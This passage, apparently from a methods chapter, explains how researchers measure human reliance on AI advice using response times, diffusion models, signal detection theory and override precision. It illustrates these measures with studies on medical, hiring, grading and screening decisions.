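The boxes saved about four seconds per case. With either explanation, physicians spent less than a second longer on wrong advice than on right advice, and the researchers found no evidence that the correctness of the advice affected the time. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were also wrong. Reporting only the time saved and the accuracy on right advice would have made the boxes look like a plain improvement.

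The researchers also calculated what they called simple trust, the percentage by which a diagnosis aligned with the advice divided by the seconds spent considering it. If complete agreement counts as 100 percent, a physician who agrees completely scores 10 after 10 seconds and 5 after 20 seconds. Quick disagreement gives a large negative score, and slow agreement or disagreement gives a score near zero. Boxes raised simple trust by about the same amount on right and wrong advice, so they seem to have encouraged quick agreement in general.

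The researchers describe simple trust as reliance without verification, which is probably too strong. The physicians had opened the film before the advice appeared, so some of them had checked it before timing began. A physician who had already spotted a collapsed lung could accept that diagnosis in two seconds and would get a very high score for uncritical reliance. The score rises whether people agree more or just answer faster, so it is best to report agreement and time separately alongside the score. Since every physician saw some kind of explanation, the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

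### Caution or weak evidence

If an explanation makes people slower, they may be demanding more evidence before they answer, or the explanation may have made the evidence harder to interpret. Psychologists separate these possibilities with the *drift diffusion model*, which treats a choice between two answers as a running total of evidence. The total moves up and down at random but tends to drift in one direction. Each answer has a boundary, and the person gives that answer when the total reaches it.

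*Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) writes the change in the total X over a very short time dt as

dX = v dt + σ dW

The *drift rate* v is the average speed at which evidence builds up. It is high when the evidence is clear or the person is good at reading it. The term dW is random noise, and σ sets its size. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution, because a wider separation means more evidence is needed for a decision. The recorded time is the time the total takes to reach a boundary plus a *non-decision time* for steps such as seeing the screen and pressing the button.

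Let the upper boundary be the correct answer, start the total at the midpoint, and set σ to 1. The model then predicts

Accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−av))

Mean decision time = (a ÷ 2v) × tanh(av ÷ 2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) gives the same formulas with boundaries at plus and minus a, so its a is half the distance used here.

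With v = 1 and a = 2, the product av is 2. Accuracy is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.135), or 88 percent, and the mean decision time is 1 × tanh(1), or 0.76 seconds. Changing one quantity at a time gives the other rows:

| | v | a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| More caution | 1 | 3 | 95% | 1.36 s |
| Weaker evidence | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 s |
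| Less caution | 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.48 s |
| Stronger evidence | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |

More caution and weaker evidence both slow people down, but caution raises accuracy from 88 to 95 percent, while weaker evidence lowers it to 73 percent. In the last two rows, both people decide equally quickly, but their accuracy is very different because one has a clear case and the other settles for less evidence. With no useful evidence (v = 0), someone with a = 2 takes one second on average to decide and is right half the time.

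Researchers have to estimate v and a from the response times and answers they observe. Wagenmakers and colleagues devised a simplified version of the model, EZ-diffusion, to do this. As *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* explains, it needs only the accuracy and the mean and variance of the response times.

Accuracy fixes the product of v and a. An accuracy of 88 percent means av = 2, which fits both v = 1, a = 2 and v = 0.5, a = 4. The first pair predicts a response-time variance of about 0.34 seconds squared and the second about 5.5, so the observed variance shows which pair is right. The non-decision time, spent on things other than deciding, is the recorded mean minus the predicted mean decision time. If the variance is 0.34, the predicted decision time is about 0.76 seconds, so a recorded mean of 1.26 seconds implies a non-decision time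 of about half a second.

This simplicity depends on assumptions that fit decisions made with AI advice poorly. According to *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*, the equations require the total to start exactly midway between the boundaries, and the drift rate, starting point and non-decision time to stay the same from trial to trial. But people who usually accept advice start closer to accepting it, some films are harder than others, and a long explanation takes longer to read than a short one. Paid online participants also have many lapses of attention and make many fast guesses, and *Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions* notes the criticism that both can easily distort the estimates.

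Fuller versions of the model drop some of these assumptions but need many more trials, including many errors. A study with 15 cases per person doesn't have enough of either. The model also fits a quick judgement better than a decision in which a clinician reads a paragraph, goes back to the film and then changes their mind.

### Are people more cautious with AI advice?

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) applied a model of this type to advice about X-rays in two experiments. Lay people saw X-rays of arms, hands, legs and feet, half of them with a fracture. Above each X-ray was a short piece of advice without an explanation, such as "AI: Fractured", and participants pressed one key to agree or another to disagree. The advice supposedly came from an AI in one block and from people in the other. Each block had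 196 X-rays, which is enough for this kind of modelling.

In Experiment 1, which had 46 participants, the human advice supposedly came from other participants. People took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to AI advice than to human advice, although they agreed with both about equally often. In Experiment 2, which had another 46 participants, the human advice supposedly came from trained radiologists, and people took 47 milliseconds longer to respond to AI advice.

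To find out why, van Maanen and colleagues used a relative of the diffusion model, the *linear ballistic accumulator*. It keeps separate totals of the evidence for "agree" and "disagree". Each total rises at a steady rate, and the first to reach a threshold determines the answer. A higher threshold means more caution, and a faster rise means stronger evidence. In both experiments the rate of rise was about the same for AI and human advice, but thresholds were mostly higher for AI advice. The researchers concluded that people were slower with the AI because they wanted more evidence before answering, not because they gave its advice less weight.

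The evidence that people were more cautious about agreeing with AI than with humans is fairly good in Experiment 1. When the advice was right, the estimated probability that they had a higher threshold for agreeing with the AI was 99 percent. The evidence is weaker in Experiment 2, where that probability was 82 percent, and the probability of a higher threshold for disagreeing with right advice from the AI was 31 percent, which points the other way. The extra caution towards AI was also small. People's general tendency to agree with advice from any source was 5 to 30 times as large. Response times were still useful, because counting only agreements in Experiment 1 would have missed the caution entirely.

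The same experiments also show a limit of comparing response times on wrong and right advice. In Experiment 1, people were 125 milliseconds slower on wrong advice and agreed with 26 percent of it, compared with 82 percent of right advice. In Experiment 2, participants distinguished the two at least as well, agreeing with 22 percent of wrong advice and 84 percent of right advice, but the statistical model that best fitted their response times included no difference between wrong and right advice. So people can recognise wrong advice without slowing down. This is quite likely when the error is easy to see, and the researchers had deliberately chosen the clearest fractures. The lack of a time difference doesn't by itself show blind acceptance, but it is a reason to look at the decisions.

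Differences in how people treat AI and human sources can reflect drift rate rather than caution. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 102 Colombian students whether they would rather consult an AI or a person in each of 30 imaginary situations. Students leaned towards the AI on factual questions and towards a person on social ones. In a diffusion model, this pattern appeared in the drift rate, which averaged 1.26 towards the AI on factual questions and 0.70 towards a person on social ones, with almost no initial bias either way.

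The estimated drift rates also matched how strongly students said they preferred one source, with an average correlation of 0.74. This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because students expressed both their choice and its strength by moving the same slider, which by itself would produce some of the correlation. Choosing whom to ask is also a different decision from judging advice that has already arrived, so the two results can both be right.

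### How briefly people look at explanations

Response times are most useful for checking whether people could have read an explanation at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare explanation formats on the task of predicting whether a university student will graduate or drop out, but found that many participants hardly looked at the explanations.

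The analysis covers 283 people who each judged 15 students in two steps. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw which facts about the student had influenced it most, shown as coloured highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text. In 44.8 percent of cases, people spent less than 5 seconds on this step.

In a later round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants given that explanation, 87 percent missed the instruction. But it was in the easiest case of the set, where every participant's first answer was right and the AI agreed with it, so they had little reason to read on. The test shows that people skip explanations they don't need, but not whether they also skip them when the AI disagrees.

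People took only 54 percent as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed, after adjusting for the type of explanation and other factors. This suggests that they read more when the AI disagreed. If this pattern is general, even good explanations have little chance to make a difference in an experiment where the AI mostly agrees with people.

Spillner and colleagues expected the fastest participants to be the careless ones and to do worse. They did not:

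| Time taken over the choice | First choice correct | Final choice correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2 s | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 s | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 s | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 s | 64.6% | 66.8% |

The slow decisions include more disagreements with the AI, and people do badly in disagreements. They switched to the AI's answer in 48 percent of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 66 percent of those where it was wrong. Both figures are below the overall accuracy of 72.3 percent, so any group of decisions with an unusually large share of disagreements will tend to look inaccurate. We therefore can't conclude from the last column that thinking about the advice makes people worse. To find out whether more time helps, a researcher would have to vary the time people get, as in designs that force them to slow down.

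People who spend longer on an explanation do not necessarily examine it more critically. Participants took about 4 times as long with a text as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 1.9 times as long with highlighting, though all three gave the same kind of information. The odds that they would switch to the AI's answer were 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation. But participants with no previous experience of AI who saw the text switched in 77 percent of disagreements where the AI was right and 73 percent where it was wrong. They had apparently read the text, and it persuaded them almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Those with experience switched in 51 percent of disagreements where the AI was right and 37 percent where it was wrong.

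These comparisons between formats need some caution because the text and bar chart were part of the later round, which used a different model, and because the estimate of 6.5 is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 22.

### Separating reading from thinking

The fourfold difference between text and no explanation is probably mostly reading time, as the researchers suspect. Format alone can change response time. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations for an AI assistant on a simulated smartwatch with 44 people. People selected a recommended action faster when a wordy explanation was cut to four short labelled items (the user's activity, object, location and goal). They also accepted more recommendations when these short explanations were always on screen. The faster acceptance is weak evidence of greater trust, because people had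 less to read and were less satisfied with the short version.

One remedy is to start timing after people have read the explanation. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a pupil would pass a course. Some saw only an AI's prediction. Others also saw an explanation written by a language model in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared and the timer started only when it was complete.

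Even so, people given extremely persuasive explanations took much longer than the other groups, and their times varied a great deal. The three styles of explanation were similar in length and reading difficulty, so neither is likely to explain the delay. The extra time did not help, as accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase was only marginally significant with mildly persuasive explanations, and it seemed to taper off with extremely persuasive ones. Where reliance rose, much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues call their analysis of response times exploratory, so the findings on timing need to be replicated.

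Starting the timer late solves one problem, but it gives the explanation groups an advantage. They could study the case while the words were appearing, and people who saw only the prediction had no such extra time. Some may have decided before the timer started, while slow readers were still reading after it did. This affects comparisons between explanation styles less than comparisons with no explanation.

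Researchers can also control for reading time by measuring reading speed separately or showing a placebo explanation of the same length. The simplest control is still to compare response times for wrong and right advice within each group, as long as the explanations for both are equally long.

### Skewed times and time pressure

Response times can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so a few very long ones can raise the mean far above the median. For example, five decisions that take 4, 5, 6, 7 and 68 seconds have a mean of 18 seconds and a median of 6, and the person who took 68 seconds may simply have been distracted. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, the mean time for the final decision was 13.2 seconds and the median was 5.9.

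Researchers often analyse the logarithm of response time to reduce the influence of very long responses. But a logarithm turns differences into ratios, so an effect can look smaller when explanations add reading time. In the invented example, 16 seconds is 33 percent longer than 12. If reading an explanation adds 3 seconds to both, 19 seconds is only 27 percent longer than 15. The extra scrutiny of wrong advice seems to have shrunk, although the difference is still 4 seconds. Researchers who use logarithms should therefore also report the difference in seconds.

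Others remove extreme times. Marusich and colleagues dropped decisions that took more than three standard deviations longer than the same person's average, which removed 145 of 6,400. van Maanen and colleagues used a limit of two standard deviations in either direction. Such rules get rid of interruptions, but they can also remove the occasions on which someone stopped to investigate a suspicious piece of advice, which are the ones the study is about. It is worth checking whether a rule removes more decisions on wrong advice than on right advice. (With ten or fewer decisions per person, the three-standard-deviation rule can't remove anything, however long the pause.)

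Time pressure affects the results more directly. In the diffusion model, hurrying brings the boundaries closer together. With v = 1, reducing a from 3 to 2 saves 0.6 seconds and lowers accuracy from 95 to 88 percent, although the person understands the evidence equally well. The fracture experiments deliberately put people under pressure by showing a message to answer faster after an unpredictable delay, so that nobody could learn a fixed deadline. This suits models of quick decisions, but it may also have removed much of the checking people would otherwise do.

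A deadline can erase the difference in response time between wrong and right advice. If everyone in the invented example had to answer within 13 seconds, the group without heat maps could not take its usual 16 seconds over wrong advice, and its response times would look much more like those of the group with heat maps. Staff in a busy clinic face a similar limit, so their quick acceptance of advice may reflect workload more than trust.

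## Detecting unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Response times can suggest that someone looked twice at a piece of advice, but they can't show whether the person found anything wrong.

### Three things to detect

Besides unusual inputs and wrong outputs, a person working with an AI model may need to detect an anomaly in the world, such as pneumonia in a patient or a knife in a suitcase.

A person can be good at detecting unusual inputs and bad at detecting wrong outputs, or the reverse, because the two don't always occur together. A model trained on adults may still diagnose a child's pneumonia correctly, and it may miss pneumonia on an ordinary adult X-ray. A clinician who is good at finding pneumonia also isn't necessarily good at telling when the model is wrong about it, because the clinician and the model may fail on the same X-rays.

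Software can flag an unusual input by comparing it with the training data, but it needs the right answer to confirm that an output is wrong.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two situations apart from how readily they report a problem. For AI advice, the *hit rate* H is the share of wrong advice that a person rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* F is the share of correct advice that the person rejects.

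The theory assumes that each piece of advice arouses some level of suspicion. Wrong advice arouses more on average, but some right advice arouses more than some wrong advice. In the standard version, suspicion follows one bell curve for right advice and another of the same width for wrong advice, and the person rejects any advice when their suspicion exceeds a threshold.

*Sensitivity*, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A higher c means that the person needs more evidence before rejecting advice, and so accepts more of it. The formulas are

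d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, z is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent.

Someone with d′ = 1 and c = 0 rejects 69 percent of wrong advice and 31 percent of right advice. Someone with the same d′ but c = 1 rejects 31 percent and 7 percent, respectively. The second person catches far fewer errors but is equally good at telling wrong advice from right.

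In the invented example, people without heat maps reject 9 of the 20 wrong diagnoses and 11 of the 80 right ones. This gives

d′ = −0.126 − (−1.092) = 0.97

c = −½(−0.126 − 1.092) = 0.61

The same calculation for people with heat maps completes the table:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate (H) | 9/20 = 45% | 5/20 = 25% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 11/80 = 13.8% | 5/80 = 6.3% |
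| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.61 | 1.10 |

The heat maps cut rejections of both wrong and right advice by about half. If they had raised c to 1.10 and left d′ at 0.97, people would have rejected 27 percent of wrong advice and 5.6 percent of right advice, almost exactly the observed rates. So the heat maps mainly made people more likely to accept advice, as the earlier comparison of scores also suggested.

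When one person judges these 100 films, d′ typically varies by about 0.35 in either direction by chance. The drop of 0.11 is small enough that only an average over many people could distinguish it from chance.

Small tests have a further problem. If someone catches every error, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of rejections and one to the number of cases:

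H = (hits + 0.5) ÷ (number of wrong outputs + 1)

The correction for F has the same form. Suppose a test has 15 cases, 4 of them with wrong advice, and someone rejects the advice in all 4 and in 1 of the 11 cases with correct advice. The corrected rates are 0.90 and 0.125, so d′ is 2.43. If the person had caught only 3 errors, d′ would have been 1.67. Because one case changes d′ this much, Peh and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity across several sets of material.

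These calculations also treat every rejection as a detection, but a person in a two-step procedure may keep their first answer out of stubbornness. A researcher can measure detection more directly by asking after each case whether the advice seemed right and calculating H and F from the replies. This also identifies people who notice an error but follow the advice anyway.

### How much suspicion the stakes justify

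A criterion of 0.61 isn't good or bad in itself. The best threshold depends on how often the advice is wrong and on what each mistake costs. Peh and colleagues, who are designing tests of how well people work with AI assistants, give the standard formula for it. In terms of advice, a person should reject when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by a ratio of at least

β* = (share of advice that is right ÷ share that is wrong) × (value of accepting right advice + cost of rejecting it) ÷ (value of rejecting wrong advice + cost of accepting it)

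To compare β* with a person's criterion, we need to put it on the same scale. With two bell curves of equal width, the evidence ratio at a distance x from the midpoint is e^(d′x). Setting this equal to β* gives the ideal criterion:

c* = ln β* ÷ d′

Suppose both kinds of mistake in the invented example matter equally. Right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so β* is 4. For the group without heat maps, c* is ln 4 ÷ 0.966, or 1.44. Their actual criterion is lower, at 0.61, so they reject too much of the model's advice.

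If accepting wrong advice instead does eight times as much harm as rejecting right advice, then β* is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 and c* is −0.72. The same people, making the same decisions, are then much too accepting of advice.

The heat maps raised c to 1.10. This moved people closer to the ideal c for equal stakes, which is 1.61 at their slightly lower d′, but further from the ideal for unequal stakes. So a developer can't call the change an improvement without specifying how serious each kind of mistake is.

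When sensitivity is low, getting the threshold right helps only a little. Under equal stakes, the group without heat maps would get about 81 films right with an ideal threshold, compared with 78 now and 80 for someone who accepts everything. Under the unequal stakes, they would have to reject 59 percent of the right advice to catch 89 percent of the wrong advice, so the model would be hardly any use. If an explanation raised d′ to 2, they would get about 89 films right with an ideal threshold under equal stakes.

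### Human oversight as a detection task

Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight of AI systems in high-risk settings, but often don't specify how to tell whether it works. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose evaluating oversight as a signal detection task. They argue that oversight is effective only if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system. Many of these risks come from inaccurate or unfair outputs, so effective oversight depends heavily on whether the overseer can detect them.

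They argue for using signal detection theory because overseers can fail in two ways that call for different remedies. An overseer with low sensitivity can't tell good outputs from bad ones, and may need training or better information. An overseer with a high criterion may see the warning signs but report few problems, perhaps because each report delays the work. Telling this overseer to be more careful could help, but the same instruction would only make the low-sensitivity overseer reject more outputs, both good and bad.

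This is straightforward to apply to inaccurate outputs because the ground truth determines which rejections are hits. Unfairness is harder because, as Langer and colleagues point out, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Without one, d′ has no definite value. Suppose a hiring model recommends 30 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants, and an overseer objects. The objection is a hit if the standard is equal recommendation rates, but it might be a false alarm if the standard is equal treatment for equally qualified applicants.

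Detection is only part of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, but separates it from intervention, which requires the opportunity, ability and resources to stop or override the system. A clinician who is good at telling wrong diagnoses from correct ones (a high d′) can do little for the patient without a way to change the diagnosis.

### Transparent models and unusual apartments

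*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. Across four preregistered experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York City apartment prices with a model's help.

The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants saw a *clear* model, with the weights on screen, and others saw a *black box*, with only the features and the predicted price. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price for nearly all the apartments in the test, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model. The clear model showed the whole calculation accurately,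 which most explanations of AI models do not.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw ten ordinary apartments, then two unusual ones. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

People with the clear two-feature model predicted the model's output best. But on the three-bathroom apartment, people with clear models stayed closer to the inflated price than people with black boxes did. The other odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real and had a known selling price. People with clear models estimated that price less accurately than people with black boxes did, and people with no model were more accurate than both groups. A repeat with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth gave similar results.

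On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-feature model's predictions no more closely than the eight-feature black box's, so there was no general rise in acceptance like the one the heat maps caused in the invented example. The clear models specifically made people worse at correcting mistakes. This looks more like a loss of sensitivity, although the researchers couldn't calculate d′ because people gave prices rather than accepting or rejecting advice.

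In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, and the harm from clear models disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons. The weights may have overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout unless they had already studied the apartment. Or people may have stuck close to the number on the screen. In the first two experiments, that number was their own guess at the model's output, and people with the clear two-feature model guessed the output well, even when that output was far too high.

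The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guess. Half the participants saw a red message on two odd apartments about their unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. Among participants who didn't see the message, those with the clear model again corrected less, so the guess can't have been the whole reason. People who saw the message corrected more, and the clear model no longer made a significant difference for them.

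This fits the overload explanation, but nobody measured overload directly. The warnings were also better than any real system could provide, because they named the exact oddity and appeared on every odd apartment and no ordinary one. A real detector of unusual inputs would raise false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley's work on automation suggests that people would learn to ignore it. The experiment shows that a perfect warning can undo the harm, but an imperfect one might undo less of it.

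Even successful correction wouldn't have shown that people understood the model. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* notes that detecting a mistake, in its sense of the term, doesn't imply knowing why the model made it, since someone may simply think the price looks too high. Conversely, the people who could best predict the model's output were no better at correcting it.

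### When explanations help with anomalies

Explanations look more useful when researchers measure how well people find the anomaly itself. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups, each working with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone diagnosed anomalies in two sessions, one with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without. The researchers recorded how many anomalies people diagnosed correctly and how long they took, and used surveys to measure trust, mental workload, confidence and situational awareness.

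People performed better with explanations and reported more trust and confidence. The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust. Trust that rises with explanations but not with accuracy would be close to the opposite of calibrated. However, each accuracy level had only about ten people, so comparisons between levels could easily have missed a real difference. The comparison of sessions with and without explanations is more sensitive because each person served as their own control.

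The improvement in diagnosis could have come from people accepting more of the agent's correct recommendations rather than catching more of its errors. To tell which, the researchers would need to report performance separately for correct and wrong recommendations, as in the calculation of H and F.

A follow-up study, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), compared two levels of explanation for simulated spacecraft anomalies. The basic version gave likelihoods in words, and the advanced version gave numbers with detailed justifications. Performance fell when the agent's diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced version helped most in those cases. This is encouraging because a person's judgement can add the most when the agent is uncertain. However, low likelihoods already warn the user that a diagnosis may be wrong, and the most dangerous errors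 come without that warning.

### Wrong outputs in hiring and grading

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores, without warning them that some scores were wrong. Three scores were accurate and three were 40 percent too low. Half the participants also saw explanations. People's ratings moved away from the wrong scores, but they moved less when people had explanations. The explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate.

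A general increase in reliance could also explain why people seemed worse at telling wrong scores from right ones when they saw explanations. For example, someone might read a CV, correctly put the applicant at 80, and then move halfway towards the algorithm's score. If that score is 48, they enter 64, which is 16 points away from the algorithm. If an explanation persuades them to move three quarters of the way, they enter 56, which is only 8 points away. When the algorithm's score is also 80, they enter 80 either way. Greater reliance changes the entered score only when the person and the algorithm disagree, so the accurate cases can't rule it out.

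All the errors in that experiment were underestimates, and the direction of an error can matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out that the fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others that an AI had.

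When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.39 points if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an AI's. The researchers' regression estimated a larger difference between the two, 0.30 points or 22 percent. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

So people may not apply a single criterion to all of a system's errors. If a researcher plants only harsh errors, or only generous ones, the hit rate may not apply to the other kind. Goulas and colleagues also showed every teacher a wrong grade, so their experiment measured correction but not false alarms.

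### Noticing that a model has broken down

A model can also work well at first and then get worse, for example because a hospital changes its equipment. The person using it then has to notice the change as well as judge each output. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe the participants as physicians, though more than a third were final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. They had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90 percent in the first ten cases to 60, 50 and finally 0.

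In the last ten cases, all of the advice was wrong, and the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the sound itself, as an extra sign of a fault. Participants still got only 58 percent of these cases right, so they followed the advice about 42 percent of the time. Those who recorded a first answer before seeing the advice got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for the others. Their first answers had not become less accurate, so the advice lowered the accuracy of their final answers.

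Participants rejected most of the wrong advice in the last ten cases, but only 12.5 percent mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5 percent reported it when asked directly. They may have treated each disagreement as a difference of opinion about one heart sound. Their average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03, and their average confidence in their own answers fell about as much, from 3.39 to 3.04. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

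The last ten cases included no correct advice, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 58 percent reflects error detection and how much reflects a general readiness to disagree.

### Why people miss rare errors

The participants in that study encountered many errors. People who work with good models encounter very few, and people tend to miss things they rarely find. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only 1 percent of them did.

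Part of the reason is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. They also have a good reason to raise their criterion. When errors are rare, a suspicious-looking output is more likely to be a false alarm, so β* goes up. The table shows the effect on an ideal reviewer with d′ = 2, when both kinds of mistake matter equally:

| Model accuracy | β* | c* | Wrong advice caught | Errors missed per 10,000 cases |
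| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 0.69 | 62% | about 760 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.47 | 32% | about 340 |
| 99% | 99 | 2.30 | 10% | about 90 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As the model improves, fewer errors get through, which matters most to patients. But the reviewer also catches a smaller share of the model's errors, so a hospital can't count on human review to catch most of the errors a very good model makes.

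The ideal reviewer catches more errors when accepting wrong advice does more harm. If it does eight times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the ideal reviewer of the 99 percent accurate model catches about 40 percent of its errors and rejects about 1 percent of its right advice. But people may adjust to how rarely they find an error instead of how much harm it would do.

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 students looked for forbidden items in simulated subway baggage with an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Here d′ measures detection of forbidden items, not of wrong advice. When the aid displayed only "Danger" or "Safe", the students and the aid together had a d′ about 70 percent higher than the aid alone at the lowest accuracy, but only 11 percent higher at the highest.

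Better aids also leave fewer errors to find. By design, about 9 of every 58 "Safe" messages from the least accurate aid were wrong, compared with 3 of every 66 from the most accurate. Even when the most accurate aid also indicated how sure it was, people using it had a d′ of 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56. These figures are rough because there were only six people at each accuracy level. The experiment also didn't test the effect of rarity, since 30 percent of the bags contained a forbidden item.

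It is therefore risky to apply hit rates from experiments to everyday work. Researchers often make the AI's advice wrong in a fifth or more of cases. Participants soon learn that errors are common, especially if they get feedback, and may well catch a larger share of them than they would at work. However, testing at realistic error rates requires many more cases. If a model is right 99 percent of the time, a participant would have to judge about 2,000 cases to see the 20 errors in the invented example.

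## Whether overrides are correct

A clinician who notices that an AI's diagnosis is wrong helps the patient only by replacing it with a better one. Hospitals can easily calculate the override rate, the share of the AI's advice that clinicians override, because the software records both the advice and the final entry. But this rate doesn't show whether the overridden diagnoses were wrong.

In the invented example, people without heat maps override 20 of the 100 diagnoses, and the model is wrong on exactly 20. Only 9 of the overrides are of wrong diagnoses, and the other 11 replace right ones. A manager who knew only the two totals might wrongly think that trust was perfectly calibrated. Finding the error requires the ground truth, which organisations that log overrides, such as courts and benefits offices, often don't have.

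### Justified and correct overrides

An override is justified if the advice was wrong, and correct if the new answer is right. In a yes-or-no task, every justified override is also correct, but with more possible answers, a person can reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer.

Suppose a clinician chooses among several diagnoses and overrides the model ten times. The model is wrong in six of those cases, and the clinician chooses the right diagnosis in four of the six. So 60 percent of the overrides are justified and 40 percent are correct. Both figures can matter, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia may spare the patient needless antibiotics even if the clinician's diagnosis is also wrong.

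Some tasks also have better and worse wrong answers. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), each trial had one best target, two middling ones and one worst. The researchers counted an override of a poor suggestion as appropriate only if the new choice was better, though it didn't have to be the best target. Their definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance don't cover someone who rejects a suggested middling target and picks the worst one, because that person has neither accepted bad advice nor rejected good advice. The study's separate points score does reflect the mistake.

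### Override precision

Override precision is the share of overrides that produce the correct answer. In the invented example, 9 of 20 overrides (45 percent) are correct without heat maps, and 5 of 10 (50 percent) are correct with them.

In a yes-or-no task, overriding wrong advice gains a right answer and overriding right advice loses one. The definitions in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) imply that

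Final accuracy − model accuracy = (correct overrides − incorrect overrides) ÷ number of cases

So people improve on the model only if their override precision is above 50 percent. People without heat maps override the model correctly on 9 films and wrongly on 11, so they score 78 compared with the model's 80. People with heat maps override it correctly on 5 films and wrongly on 5, so their score equals the model's.

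With more than two possible answers, the break-even point is lower, because swapping one wrong answer for another doesn't change accuracy. The clinician with ten overrides gained four correct diagnoses and lost four, breaking even with a precision of only 40 percent.

Precision also depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. Someone who overrides yes-or-no advice at random will have a precision equal to the model's error rate, which is 20 percent in the invented example, so the precision of 45 percent there is well above chance. If the same people used a model that was right on 95 films out of 100, and still rejected 45 percent of wrong advice and 13.8 percent of right advice, they would override about 2 wrong diagnoses and 13 right ones. Their precision would fall to about 15 percent, although they would be just as good at telling wrong advice from right. Precision is therefore a fair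 way to compare groups who see the same cases, but a poor way to compare studies.

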